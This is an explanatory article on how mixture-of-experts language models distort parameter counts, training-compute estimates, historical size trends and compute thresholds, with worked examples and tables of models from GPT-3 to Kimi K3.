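# How mixture-of-experts models distort parameter counts, effective-compute estimates and compute thresholds

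## What is counted: total parameters, active parameters and training operations

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model is a neural network in which a small component, the router, sends each piece of input to a few of many parallel sub-networks, the experts. Researchers proposed the idea in 1991, and many large language models now use it. A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It stores what it has learned in its parameters, the numerical weights that training adjusts. A dense model uses every parameter to process each token, while an MoE model leaves most of them unused for any given token, a property known as routed sparsity.

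For a dense model, one parameter count gives the memory the model needs and, together with the number of training tokens, the number of operations used to train it. An MoE model needs two counts. Total parameters are all the stored weights, and active parameters are the weights used to process one token. The sparsity ratio is total parameters divided by active parameters, which is 1 for a dense model.

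The arithmetic from here on uses a hypothetical model trained on 10 trillion tokens. It has 100 billion total parameters and 10 billion active parameters, so its sparsity ratio is 10.

### How routing works

Most current language models are transformers, stacks of layers that each contain two blocks. The attention block lets a token draw on information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward block then transforms each token separately. In most or all layers, an MoE transformer replaces the feed-forward block with a set of experts, each a small feed-forward network with its own weights.

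The modern form of the mechanism comes from Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, who built it into an older kind of language model, the LSTM. The router multiplies the vector that represents the token by a small trainable matrix, which yields one score per expert. It keeps the top k scores, discards the others, and converts the ones it kept into positive weights that add up to one. Those k experts process the token, and the layer adds up their outputs according to the weights:

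y = G₁(x)E₁(x) + G₂(x)E₂(x) + … + Gₙ(x)Eₙ(x)

Here x is the token's vector, Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and Gᵢ(x) is the weight the router gives that output. The weight is zero for every expert outside the top k, so the computer can skip those experts. The router chooses experts separately for each token.

Without correction, the router tends to keep picking the same few experts. Shazeer and colleagues observed this and attributed it to a feedback loop in which the favoured experts train faster, so the router picks them even more. They added penalties for uneven use to the training objective. Balance also matters for counting, because an expert that the router never picks adds to the total parameter count but does no computation.

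Their results already show how far the two counts can drift apart. The best earlier LSTM on their benchmark had 151 million parameters and used 151 million multiply-and-add steps per token, one for each weight. Their cheapest large MoE model had 4.3 billion parameters and used 8.9 million steps. (Both parameter counts leave out the layers that handle the vocabulary.)

Plenty of an MoE model stays dense. Every token passes through the attention blocks, through the router, and through the un-embedding matrix that turns the final vector into a prediction over the vocabulary. Some designs also keep the first few layers dense, or add a shared expert that processes every token; the operation count in *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) has separate terms for both. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) gives a simple formula for the basic case:

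active parameters = attention + (feed-forward ÷ s) + un-embedding

where s is the number of experts divided by the number active per token. Suppose the invented model has 128 experts in each layer and the router picks 8, so that s is 16. Let the experts hold 96 billion parameters and everything else 4 billion: 3.2 billion for attention and 0.8 billion for the two vocabulary matrices. One token then uses 96 ÷ 16 = 6 billion expert parameters plus the 4 billion that are always on, which makes 10 billion.

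So a model can run one expert in sixteen and still have a sparsity ratio of only 10. Published "sparsity" figures therefore need careful reading. In *Parameters vs FLOPs*, Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025) define sparsity as the share of experts that stay inactive, which is 94 per cent here. They warn that this share alone does not give the active parameter count.

### Six operations per parameter per token

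The unit of training compute is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. The usual estimate for a dense transformer is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

with C the training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The rule goes back to Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. In the forward pass, which produces the model's prediction, each weight multiplies one number and adds the product to a running sum. That makes 2 FLOP per parameter per token.

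Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how each weight should change and takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. Marius Hobbhahn and Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, explained this ratio by examining the matrix multiplications. At each layer, the backward pass computes one gradient for the layer's own weights and another to pass to the layer below, and each takes a multiplication as large as the forward one. That adds 4 FLOP, for 6 in all. The first layer has no layer below it, so its backward pass takes only as much computation as its forward pass. With very small batches, the final update of the weights also adds a noticeable amount of computation. The ratio is close to two to one for deep networks with large batches, which are the normal case.

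In an MoE model an idle expert performs no multiplications for a token in the forward pass, and no gradient from that token reaches it in the backward pass. Neither the 2 nor the 4 applies to its weights. Abnar and colleagues speak of "FLOP-free parameters" and put active parameters in the place of N. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its database of models, likewise counts only the active experts. For the invented model the two possible calculations are:

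- with active parameters, 6 × 10^10 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^23 FLOP
- with total parameters, 6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 FLOP

Only the lower figure describes arithmetic that took place. The higher one is too large by exactly the sparsity ratio.

The active-parameter rule leaves out 90 billion parameters that the developer trained, but it still accounts for the operations used to train them, because each expert trained on only part of the data. If the load is even, an expert processes 8 tokens in every 128, or 625 billion of the 10 trillion. Multiplying each group of weights by the number of tokens it processes gives 4 billion × 10 trillion plus 96 billion × 625 billion, which is 10^23. Six times that is 6 × 10^23 FLOP, the same result that the active-parameter rule gives more directly.

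Authors differ on whether to count the vocabulary matrices. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) notes that Kaplan and colleagues left embeddings out of N, while the Chinchilla study of 2022, the other standard work on how models scale, counted all parameters. Papers on sparse models still differ. *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026) excludes embeddings from the active count, while *Sparse Layers are Critical to Scaling Looped Language Models* (2026) includes them. In the invented model, the choice changes the answer by at most 8 per cent. In very small models, where the vocabulary takes up much of the network, the effect can be much larger.

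The paper on looped models also shows that active parameters measure computation rather than storage. A looped model passes each token through the same layers several times, and the paper counts those layers' parameters once per pass, so the model can have more active parameters than stored ones.

### What the rule leaves out

Attention compares each token with the other tokens in its context. The computation this takes depends on the length of the context, which parameter counts don't reflect. Kaplan and colleagues, who worked with contexts of 1,024 tokens, left this computation out of their estimate because it is small when the model's width (the length of the vector that represents a token) is well above one twelfth of the context length.

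Abnar and colleagues counted operations module by module, and their formulas can be used to estimate roughly how many operations each module requires. The figures below assume that the invented model has 48 layers and a width of 4,096. The basic rule gives 6 × 10^10 FLOP per token.

| Work outside the rule | Extra FLOP per token | Share of the rule's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, context of 2,048 tokens | 4.8 × 10^9 | 8% |
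| Attention, context of 32,768 tokens | 7.7 × 10^10 | 129% |
| Router | 3.5 × 10^8 | 0.6% |
| Recomputing the whole forward pass | 2 × 10^10 | 33% |

Kaplan and colleagues' attention term is half as large, so the two attention rows are at the high end of the published formulas. Abnar and colleagues found that, at a context of 2,048 tokens, the active-parameter rule was close to their detailed count at every level of sparsity, and closer for larger models. The rule would be less accurate for a run that used 32,768-token contexts throughout, because it omits the attention term. Sparsity also makes this omission matter more, because it reduces the feed-forward work but not the attention work.

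Recomputation saves memory by discarding intermediate results of the forward pass and calculating them again when the backward pass needs them. Doing this for the whole network raises the number of operations from 6 to 8 FLOP per active parameter per token, so the invented run takes 8 × 10^23 FLOP. Padding is harder to quantify because the amount of wasted computation depends on the implementation. Some MoE software reserves a fixed number of places for each expert in every batch. When too few tokens arrive, the software fills the empty places with zeros, which the chips still multiply. When too many arrive, the surplus tokens skip the expert.

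Recomputation and padding take up chip time but add nothing to what the model learns, so whether to count them depends on the purpose of the estimate. Hardware-based estimates include them, because they multiply the number of chips by the length of the run, the peak speed of a chip and the utilization. Utilization is the share of peak speed that the chips reach, which Epoch AI puts at 30 to 50 per cent for large runs. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre compared 23 pairs of parameter-based and hardware-based estimates and found that they differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68.

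That discrepancy is small compared with the factor of 10 that comes from entering total parameters in the rule. The hardware method can also reveal that mistake. A thousand chips, each running at 40 per cent of a peak of 10^15 operations per second, would need about 17 days for 6 × 10^23 FLOP and about 174 days for 6 × 10^24, so a rough idea of the cluster and the training dates is enough to pick the right figure.

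### Effective compute and compute-equivalent gain

Training compute measures how much arithmetic a developer spent, and better methods get more out of the same arithmetic. The compute-equivalent gain puts a number on the improvement. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, set out the procedure for techniques that developers add after the main training, but it works just as well for a change of architecture:

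1. Train a model with the old method and compute C, and measure its performance.
2. Train a model with the new method and the same C, and measure its performance.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that the old method would need to match the new result.
4. The gain is C′ ÷ C.

Both methods have to make the best use of their compute, or the comparison flatters one of them.

Suppose the invented MoE model reaches a certain loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token) after 6 × 10^23 FLOP, and a well-trained dense model would need 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP to reach the same loss. The MoE model's compute-equivalent gain is then 3. Its effective compute, which is its training compute multiplied by this gain, is 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP relative to the dense method. Calculating from total parameters gives 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which would be the correct effective compute only if the gain equaled the sparsity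 ratio of 10.

Hernandez and Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) is an early example of the use of effective compute. They estimated how much compute it would have taken to scale up 2012 models to match those of 2018, with more data and some tuning but no better algorithms. For the largest experiments, they estimated that effective compute rose 7.5-million-fold, the product of a 300,000-fold increase in actual compute and a 25-fold gain in efficiency.

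Unlike a count of operations, effective compute is defined only relative to a performance metric and a reference method. Heim and Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), call it harder to measure than training compute because it requires choosing a metric, such as loss. The invented model would have far higher effective compute measured against the LSTMs of the mid-2010s than against a modern dense transformer.

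The gain can also change with scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, therefore treat it as a function of compute, f(C), where the new method needs only C ÷ f(C) to match what the old one achieves with C. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a made-up example in which an MoE model's effective compute is 1.1 times its actual compute at 10^20 FLOP and 4 times at 10^25. Between those two runs, actual compute grows 100,000-fold and effective compute about 364,000-fold, even though no new algorithm has been invented.

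### What each number stands for

People use total parameters as a proxy for how much memory a model needs and how much knowledge it stores. At two bytes per weight, the invented model fills 200 gigabytes, while a dense model with the same active parameters would fill 20. Shazeer and colleagues started from the premise that a network's number of parameters limits its capacity to absorb information. Abnar and colleagues' tests fit this fairly well. Among models with equal loss, the sparser ones did as well as the denser ones on questions of world knowledge but worse on some reading-comprehension tasks. Abnar and colleagues suspect this is because the sparser models do less computation per token, but say this needs further analysis.

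The number of active parameters is a good proxy for the resources needed to process a token during training. It can mislead when the model is in use, because the chips must also fetch weights from memory, and the tokens in a batch use different experts. If the invented model's router spreads tokens at random, a batch of 32 tokens will need about 112 of the 128 experts in each layer. The chips then read about 88 billion weights, although each token is processed with only 10 billion. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's GPT-4, which it assumed has 1.8 trillion total parameters, costs as much to run as a dense model with 275 billion parameters when it reads a long prompt, and as much as one with about 950 billion when it generates text quickly.

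Training compute is used as a proxy for both cost and capability. It is directly linked to cost because operations take chip time, which costs money. Its link to capability rests on scaling laws, the regular fall in loss as compute grows, and has weakened. Epoch AI considers pre-training compute, the compute spent on the initial training on large amounts of text, to have been a reasonable proxy for capability when legislators drafted the European Union's AI Act. Since then, synthetic data, distillation (training one model on another's outputs) and training for reasoning have raised capability in ways that pre-training compute doesn't measure. Routed sparsity weakens the link further wherever an MoE model gains more capability per operation than a dense one.

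Mixture-of-experts models can distort three uses of these numbers. In a historical series of model sizes, a sparse model can produce a jump in parameter count without a larger training run. Estimates of algorithmic progress compare performance with compute, so using total parameters for the invented model makes its method look ten times less efficient than it was. Legal thresholds attach duties or restrictions to a fixed number, and the same mistake would wrongly put the invented model above a threshold of 10^24 FLOP.

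## The trillion-parameter models of 2020 to 2022 in the historical record of model sizes

OpenAI introduced GPT-3, a dense language model with 175 billion parameters, in May 2020. A month later, Google researchers described a translation model with 600 billion, and in January 2021 another Google team described a model with more than one trillion. Both Google models were mixtures of experts, and each took less computation to train than GPT-3. Anyone who charts model sizes over time has to decide where to put the two Google models.

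### Seven models, ranked three ways

*GShard* (Lepikhin, Lee and colleagues, 2020) describes a sparse 600-billion-parameter model trained in four days on 2,048 cores of Google's TPU chips, or 22 core-years. The paper's best dense model had 2.3 billion parameters and took 235.5 core-years. The sparse model was about 260 times as large and used less than a tenth of the core time.

In *Switch Transformers* (2021), Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer simplified the router to pick a single expert per token. Their largest model, Switch-C, has 1.571 trillion parameters, usually rounded to 1.6 trillion, and performs 890 billion operations per sequence of text. T5-XXL, the dense Google model they compared it with, has only 11 billion parameters but performs 6.3 trillion operations per sequence.

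In June 2021 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence announced Wu Dao 2.0, with 1.75 trillion parameters. The model broke Switch's record, according to Global Times' *Beijing AI academy unveils world's largest pre-trained deep learning model* (2021). Engadget's *China's gigantic multi-modal AI is no one-trick pony* reported that it was ten times larger than GPT-3 and that the academy had built its own mixture-of-experts software to train it. The academy appears not to have published the model's active parameter count or training compute.

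*GLaM* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2021) describes a much less sparse model built at Google. Its router picks two of 64 experts in every other layer, which leaves 96.6 billion of its 1.2 trillion parameters active. The paper also lists active counts for the two earlier Google models.

*Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) gives training compute for GShard and Switch. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) gives it for GPT-3 and two later dense models, DeepMind's Gopher and Google's PaLM. The GLaM entry below applies the active-parameter rule to a training run of 600 billion tokens.

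| Model | Published | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (dense) | May 2020 | 175 billion | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| GShard | June 2020 | 600 billion | 1.5 billion | 1.3 × 10^22 |
| Switch-C | January 2021 | 1.6 trillion | 1.5 billion | 8.2 × 10^22 |
| Wu Dao 2.0 | June 2021 | 1.75 trillion | unknown | unknown |
| GLaM | December 2021 | 1.2 trillion | 96.6 billion | about 3.5 × 10^23 |
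| Gopher (dense) | December 2021 | 280 billion | 280 billion | 5.5 × 10^23 |
| PaLM (dense) | April 2022 | 540 billion | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10^24 |

The three dense models rank last by total parameters but first by active parameters, at least among the six models with a known active count. From most to least training compute, the order is PaLM, Gopher, GLaM, GPT-3, Switch-C and GShard, although GLaM and GPT-3 are too close to separate.

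The sparse models also vary widely in sparsity ratio, from about 12 for GLaM to 400 for GShard and 1,000 for Switch-C. GLaM processed twice as many tokens as GPT-3 with a little over half the active parameters, so the two training runs needed roughly the same number of operations. Du and colleagues report that GLaM's run used about a third of GPT-3's energy, and they credit the architecture together with newer chips and software. Because the operation counts are so similar, the chips and software must account for most of that saving. The architecture's contribution is clearer earlier in the run. After 280 billion tokens, or about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, GLaM already matched or slightly exceeded GPT-3's scores.

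The Switch figure of 8.2 × 10^22 FLOP is probably well above the useful arithmetic. It equals the measured speed of each chip (34.4 trillion operations per second) multiplied by 1,024 chips and 27 days. By the usual rule, a model with 1.5 billion active parameters would need about 9 trillion tokens to reach that total, some nine times the text that went into T5-XXL. Padding and the matrix multiplications that Switch used to send tokens to their experts may explain part of the difference. A lower figure could put Switch-C behind GShard but would leave the rest of the order unchanged.

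### The parameter-gap study

Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) compiled a dataset of 238 notable models from the 1950s to 2022 for *Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap*, which they believed was the first study of published model sizes across architectures. A model qualified if it had more than 1,000 citations, had recognized historical importance, advanced the state of the art on a relevant benchmark, or was in important practical use. They included only the largest model from each paper.

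They fitted straight lines to the logarithm of model size. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten.

| Group | Models | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952 to 2018 | 109 | 0.1 orders of magnitude | 39 months |
| 2018 to 2022, all | 129 | 0.9 orders of magnitude | 4.2 months |
| 2018 to 2022, up to 20 billion parameters | 102 | 0.5 orders of magnitude | 8 months |
| 2018 to 2022, from 70 billion parameters | 27 | none | no identifiable trend |

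The last two rows show the gap named in the paper's title. From 2020 on, the dataset has many models below 20 billion parameters and a cluster above 70 billion, but almost nothing in between. To test whether chance could produce this gap, Villalobos and colleagues simulated 10,000 datasets with steady exponential growth and random scatter. A gap as wide as the real one had about a 1 in 100,000 probability. When they repeated the test on language models alone, the probability was 2 per cent, which is much weaker evidence against chance.

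They favoured two explanations. One was that models above about 20 billion parameters no longer fit on one multi-chip machine during training, so a developer who exceeds that size has to do the same extra engineering however large the model is, and might as well build a much larger one. The other was that GPT-3 was ten times larger than earlier language models, so rivals trying to beat it built models at least as large.

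The researchers treated sparse models differently across their analyses. They kept Switch and GShard in the growth fits at their total size. In a footnote, they warn that these early, very large models "might distort the trend" among language models above the gap, where size seemed to fall over time. Without the two models, the trend line is flat. The researchers left mixture-of-experts models out of the comparison of size with training compute because such models scale very differently from dense ones. Their appendix lists language models on both sides of the gap but includes neither Switch nor GShard.

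The paper's most quoted result, a doubling time of 4.2 months, is based on total parameters for sparse models as well as parameters for dense ones, and Villalobos and colleagues give no version without the sparse models. A few sparse models among 129 data points can't change that result much, but they matter more in the small group of 27, as the footnote shows.

### The count behind the public charts

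Villalobos and his co-authors worked at or with Epoch AI, whose database has since grown to 3,731 models. Epoch AI's *Records*, the guide to the database's fields, lists one column for parameters, defined as the number of learnable parameters in the model, and none for active parameters. But Epoch AI counts only active experts when it estimates operations for the training-compute column, so a sparse model's inactive experts add to its listed parameters but not to its listed compute.

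Our World in Data, a widely used statistics site, turns this database into charts for the public. Its chart *Parameters in notable artificial intelligence systems* (2025), as of April 2026, plotted the total number of weights. The accompanying text said that "giant models" with billions or trillions of parameters have "a significant computational cost", but did not mention mixtures of experts. The statement about cost is right for GPT-3 and PaLM, but Switch-C, which has more than nine times as many parameters as GPT-3, took at most about a quarter as much computation to train.

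By December 2026 the site had merged its charts into Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, where readers can choose between training computation, parameters and training data. The notes describe Epoch AI's methods for estimating compute but omit the instruction to count only active experts, and they don't warn about sparse models in the parameter view. Readers of that view can't tell that two neighbouring dots may represent models that differ a thousandfold in the share of weights they use.

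### How far one model can move a trend

The doubling time between two models is the number of months between them divided by the number of doublings, which is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of their sizes. Starting from GPT-3 in May 2020:

- Switch-C is 9.1 times as large, which is 3.2 doublings in 8 months, or one every 2.5 months.
- PaLM is 3.1 times as large, which is 1.6 doublings in 23 months, or one every 14 months.

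Had the faster rate continued until April 2022, the leading model would have had about 100 trillion parameters. PaLM had 540 billion.

The other columns show different trends. From GPT-3 to Switch-C, active parameters fell by a factor of about 117 and training compute fell to roughly a quarter. From GPT-3 to PaLM, compute doubled every 7.7 months, much faster than size, because Google also trained PaLM on more tokens (780 billion) than OpenAI had used for GPT-3 (300 billion).

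*Dive into Big Model Training* (2022), a survey, lists an even larger mixture-of-experts system, BaGuaLu, at 174 trillion parameters and dates it to April 2021. Drawing a line from GPT-3 to BaGuaLu gives an absurd doubling time of about five weeks.

Fitting a line through all the models, instead of joining two of them, doesn't remove the problem and can reverse its direction, because a very large sparse model raises the slope when it comes at the end of a series but lowers it when it comes near the beginning. A least-squares fit to the seven totals in the first table gives a doubling time of 33 months. This falls to 23 months without Switch-C and to 17 months with only the three dense models. These samples are far too small to estimate real growth, but they show why Villalobos and colleagues saw a decline among the largest language models.

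Dates can affect estimates of growth in model size as much as the sizes themselves. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), the paper on Gopher, dates the model to December 2020, a year before publication. The growth from GPT-3 to Gopher implies a doubling time of 28 months using the publication date, or 10 months using the model's own date. Epoch AI records the date of publication, announcement or release. Gopher is dense, so this uncertainty would remain even in a series with no sparse models.

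### Possible repairs

The simplest fix is to leave out sparse models, as Villalobos and colleagues did in their comparison of size and compute. The remaining models are then comparable, and for 2020 to 2022 they still include GPT-3, Gopher and PaLM. But this excludes GLaM, which took as much computation as GPT-3 and scored higher on average across 29 language tasks. It would also exclude a growing share of the leading models after 2022, as sparse designs spread.

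Plotting active parameters keeps the sparse models in the chart and makes each point a closer measure of the compute needed to process a token. Wu Dao 2.0 would drop out because its active parameter count is not available. Switch-C would sit at 1.5 billion, far below T5-XXL at 11 billion, even though Fedus and colleagues found that Switch-C predicted text better after the same number of training steps. GLaM would rank below GPT-3 despite outscoring it, though GLaM's different training data and longer training run may explain part of its advantage. Active parameter counts leave out whatever the idle experts contribute to performance. A dense-equivalent size would include some of that contribution, but it would have to be estimated first.

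Some newer compilations show both total and active parameters. *MoE Model Sparsity*, an interactive page, plots total parameters as bars and active parameters as dots, in order of release. Alan D. Thompson now lists both in his large table of language models. Showing both loses the least information, but it requires two published numbers per model and produces two trends, so anyone who wants a single growth rate still has to choose between them.

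Plotting training compute avoids the choice between total and active parameters and puts dense and sparse models on one scale. It suits questions about the growth of training runs better than either parameter count, but it leaves out many models. Epoch AI has a parameter count for 2,377 models and training compute for only 1,429, so at least 948 models with a known size would be missing. Compute values are also less certain. Villalobos and colleagues note that a parameter count usually follows directly from a published architecture, while compute often has to be estimated, and the Switch figure shows how much a hardware estimate can differ from the active-parameter rule. Compute also combines model size with the amount of data, so a chart of it can't show which of the two grew.

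### The case for total parameters

The total parameter count is the right number for some purposes, such as estimating the memory needed for training. In *PanGu-Σ*, Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2023) trained a sparse model with 1.085 trillion parameters at Huawei. During training, the system must store every weight, its gradient and the running averages that the training algorithm keeps for it. They estimated that this takes about 16 terabytes for a trillion parameters with Adam, a common training algorithm. Including room for the data being processed, they estimated more than 32 terabytes, which would require over 1,000 chips of the kind they had.

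They had 512. To make the model fit, they moved part of the stored data to CPU memory, which slowed training so much that they had to redesign how the system updated its experts. At 16 bytes per parameter, GPT-3 would need about 2.8 terabytes of memory, PaLM 8.6 and Switch-C 25. Other training algorithms need less, but under any one of them, a model with more total parameters needs more memory.

GShard involved a similar effort. No single device could hold all the experts, so Lepikhin and colleagues spread them over the cluster and copied the attention layers to every device. They wrote a compiler extension that produces one program for all devices, because compiling a separate program for each would have taken too long at that scale. Du and colleagues acknowledge that even after training, GLaM needs more devices than a dense model with similar computation per token, which makes it expensive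 to run when few people are using it.

Fedus and colleagues go further and argue that parameter count is a dimension of scale separate from computation. Their best evidence comes from pairs of models that perform the same number of operations per sequence. After equal numbers of training steps, Switch-Base, with 7 billion parameters, predicts text clearly better than T5-Base, with 0.2 billion. Switch-XXL, with 395 billion parameters, has the same advantage over T5-XXL.

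The results for Switch-C, the largest model Fedus and colleagues trained, limit their argument. Switch-C has four times as many parameters as Switch-XXL but performs about a seventh of the operations per sequence. It predicted text slightly worse and scored 87.7 on a reading-comprehension test, against 89.6 for Switch-XXL. Fedus and colleagues concluded that how quality depends on parameters and computation together was still poorly understood.

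Villalobos and colleagues studied model size because memory might eventually limit growth and because size helps to predict performance. Switch's total of 1.6 trillion parameters is the right figure for the memory question, but the early trillion-parameter totals are poor evidence about performance. Ren and colleagues noted in 2023 that only a few of the trillion-parameter models built by then had broad published evaluations and also performed as well as their builders had hoped.

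## The apparent shrinking and regrowth of leading models, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 without publishing its size. Leaked figures describe a mixture-of-experts model with 1.8 trillion parameters, about ten times as many as GPT-3. Growth at that rate would have produced models with close to 10 trillion parameters by the end of 2024. Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, argued in *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (2024) that leading models had shrunk instead. He estimated that OpenAI's GPT-4o had about 200 billion parameters and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 400 billion. He didn't expect the decline to last.

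### The case for shrinkage

Part of the evidence came from open-weight models. In December 2024, the two that ranked highest on the quality index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis were Mistral Large 2, with 123 billion parameters, and Llama 3.3, with 70 billion. Both are dense, and both scored higher overall than the original GPT-4. Developers could therefore match GPT-4 with far fewer parameters by then, though this doesn't prove that OpenAI and Anthropic had done so.

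For closed models, Erdil relied on prices and speeds. OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for the original GPT-4, $30 for GPT-4 Turbo and $10 for GPT-4o. GPT-4 Turbo produced at most about 55 tokens per second for each user, while GPT-4o produced 100 to 150. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $15 per million output tokens and produced about 60 tokens per second.

He gave four reasons for the reversal:

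- Demand soared after ChatGPT and GPT-4, so the cost of running models mattered more. Developers trained smaller models on more data than would minimize training compute, and probably distilled larger models into smaller ones.
- The Chinchilla study recommended fewer parameters and more data for a given amount of compute than Kaplan and colleagues had.
- Models began to reason at length before answering, which made fast, cheap tokens more valuable.
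- Synthetic data gave developers a way to spend more compute on training without enlarging the model.

The switch to Chinchilla's advice could happen only once, and Erdil expected demand to rise less abruptly in future. He also thought that better hardware would favour larger models and that larger models would make better use of long reasoning. He gave 80 per cent odds that most next-generation models, which he expected in the first half of 2025, would have more parameters than GPT-4, and about 60 per cent odds that sizes would then grow less than tenfold over the following three years.

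Erdil thought it likely that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had been distilled from larger models. If so, the models on sale shrank, but the labs' largest models may not have.

### Total and active parameters tell different stories

| Model | Released | Total parameters | Active parameters | Sparsity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 175 billion | 175 billion | 1 |
| GPT-4 (leaked, unconfirmed) | March 2023 | 1.8 trillion | about 275 billion | 6.5 |
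| Mistral Large 2 | July 2024 | 123 billion | 123 billion | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 405 billion | 405 billion | 1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 18 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 31 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 27 |

The developers disclosed every figure here except GPT-4's. *Inference economics of language models*, a later paper by Erdil, takes GPT-4's architecture from a 2023 report by Patel and Wong. They describe a model with 16 experts that uses two per token, from which Epoch AI derives about 275 billion active parameters. The decline therefore starts from an unofficial figure. The DeepSeek figures appear in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), and those for Kimi K2 in its technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025).

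From GPT-3 to GPT-4, total parameters grew tenfold but active parameters grew only 1.6-fold. From GPT-4 to Llama 3.1 405B, total parameters fell by more than three quarters while active parameters rose by almost half. Erdil's comparison with open-weight models exaggerates the drop in computation per token because it compares a sparse model's total parameters with those of dense models. For example, Mistral Large 2 has a fifteenth of GPT-4's total parameters but nearly half its active parameters.

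The regrowth also depends on whether one counts total or active parameters. Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, has over one and a half times as many total parameters as GPT-4 but about 38 per cent as many active ones. Among the models in the table with disclosed parameter counts, Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, has the most active parameters.

According to Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, the model has 93 layers, one of them dense. Its router picks 16 of 896 experts for each token, and two shared experts process every token. The model accepts text and images, handles contexts of about a million tokens, and stores its weights in a 4-bit format. Moonshot AI describes K3 as sparser than K2, but the sparsity ratio fell from 31 in K2 to 27 in K3.

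That happened because much of K3's computation takes place outside the routed experts, and outsiders misjudged how much. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) dates the announcement to 16 July and the release of the weights to 26 July, and the active count was unknown between those dates. *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* estimated it at 50 billion, which is exactly 2.8 trillion × 16 ÷ 896. That calculation treats every parameter as part of a routed expert. The true figure was 104 billion, so the estimate was too low by a factor of two even though the total and the number of experts were known. The true figure implies that about 55 billion parameters are active for every token and that the selected experts add about 49 billion.

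### Inferring size from price and speed

For a closed model, outsiders usually have neither count. Erdil's method starts from what a customer can observe and runs in four steps:

1. Record the price per million output tokens and the speed at which one user receives them.
2. Choose the hardware and its hourly cost. Erdil assumed Nvidia H200 chips at $3 an hour. At $10 per million tokens, the revenue from one token pays for 12 milliseconds of one chip.
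3. Calculate how fast, and at what cost, that hardware could run models of various sizes.
4. Allow for the developer's profit margin, and look for the size that fits both the price and the speed.

The third step needs a model of what happens inside the server. To produce a token, a chip must read the weights from memory and multiply them. These tasks can overlap, so the slower one sets the pace. In the simplest case, a dense model on one chip,

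time per token = the larger of (p × N ÷ B) and (2 × N × b ÷ C)

where p is the number of bytes per weight, N the number of parameters, B the chip's memory bandwidth, b the number of users' tokens in the batch, and C the chip's operations per second. A larger batch spreads the cost of reading the weights over more users. On an H100, the chip before the H200, reading and arithmetic take equally long at a batch of about 300, beyond which a larger batch only slows everyone down.

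Splitting the model across more chips shortens both tasks but adds communication, since the chips must combine their partial results several times in every layer. At some point another chip adds more time than it saves. *Inference economics of language models* puts the maximum speed for GPT-4 at 56 tokens per second, on 173 H100 chips. For dense models, the best achievable time per token grows roughly with the square root of the parameter count. Google's measurements for its PaLM models fit this well, at 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token for 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters.

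Erdil applied this approach to GPT-4o by comparing its speed and price with those of scaled-down versions of GPT-4. A version about one eighth of the size fitted best, which gave the figure of 200 billion parameters. He said this could easily be off by a factor of two. His guess for Claude 3.5 Sonnet was less certain, because a very well-optimized setup might have run the original GPT-4 at Sonnet's speed and price without a profit. He assumed instead that Anthropic earned a margin on a smaller model.

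Under the square-root relation, the inferred size changes with the square of the speed, so the method is sensitive to errors in speed. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* lists Kimi K3 at 32.9 tokens per second, while *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* lists it at 62.0. Taken at face value, the two readings imply sizes for the same model that differ more than threefold.

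Prices are no more reliable as evidence of a model's size. *Observations About LLM Inference Pricing* finds that size predicts price fairly well on Deep Infra, a company that hosts open models, but prices still vary among models of the same size. Competition between hosts should push prices towards cost, but a developer that is the only seller of its model faces less of that pressure.

Kimi K3 shows how quickly the conversion goes out of date. Moonshot AI's launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), gives an output price of $15 per million tokens, the same as Anthropic charged for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The higher of the two speed readings also matches Sonnet's. Someone who applied the 2024 conversion to K3 would have guessed 400 billion parameters and been wrong by a factor of seven. This doesn't refute the estimate for Sonnet, because K3 uses 4-bit weights and a more efficient form of attention,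 and chips had improved in the meantime.

### The rule of thumb for sparse models

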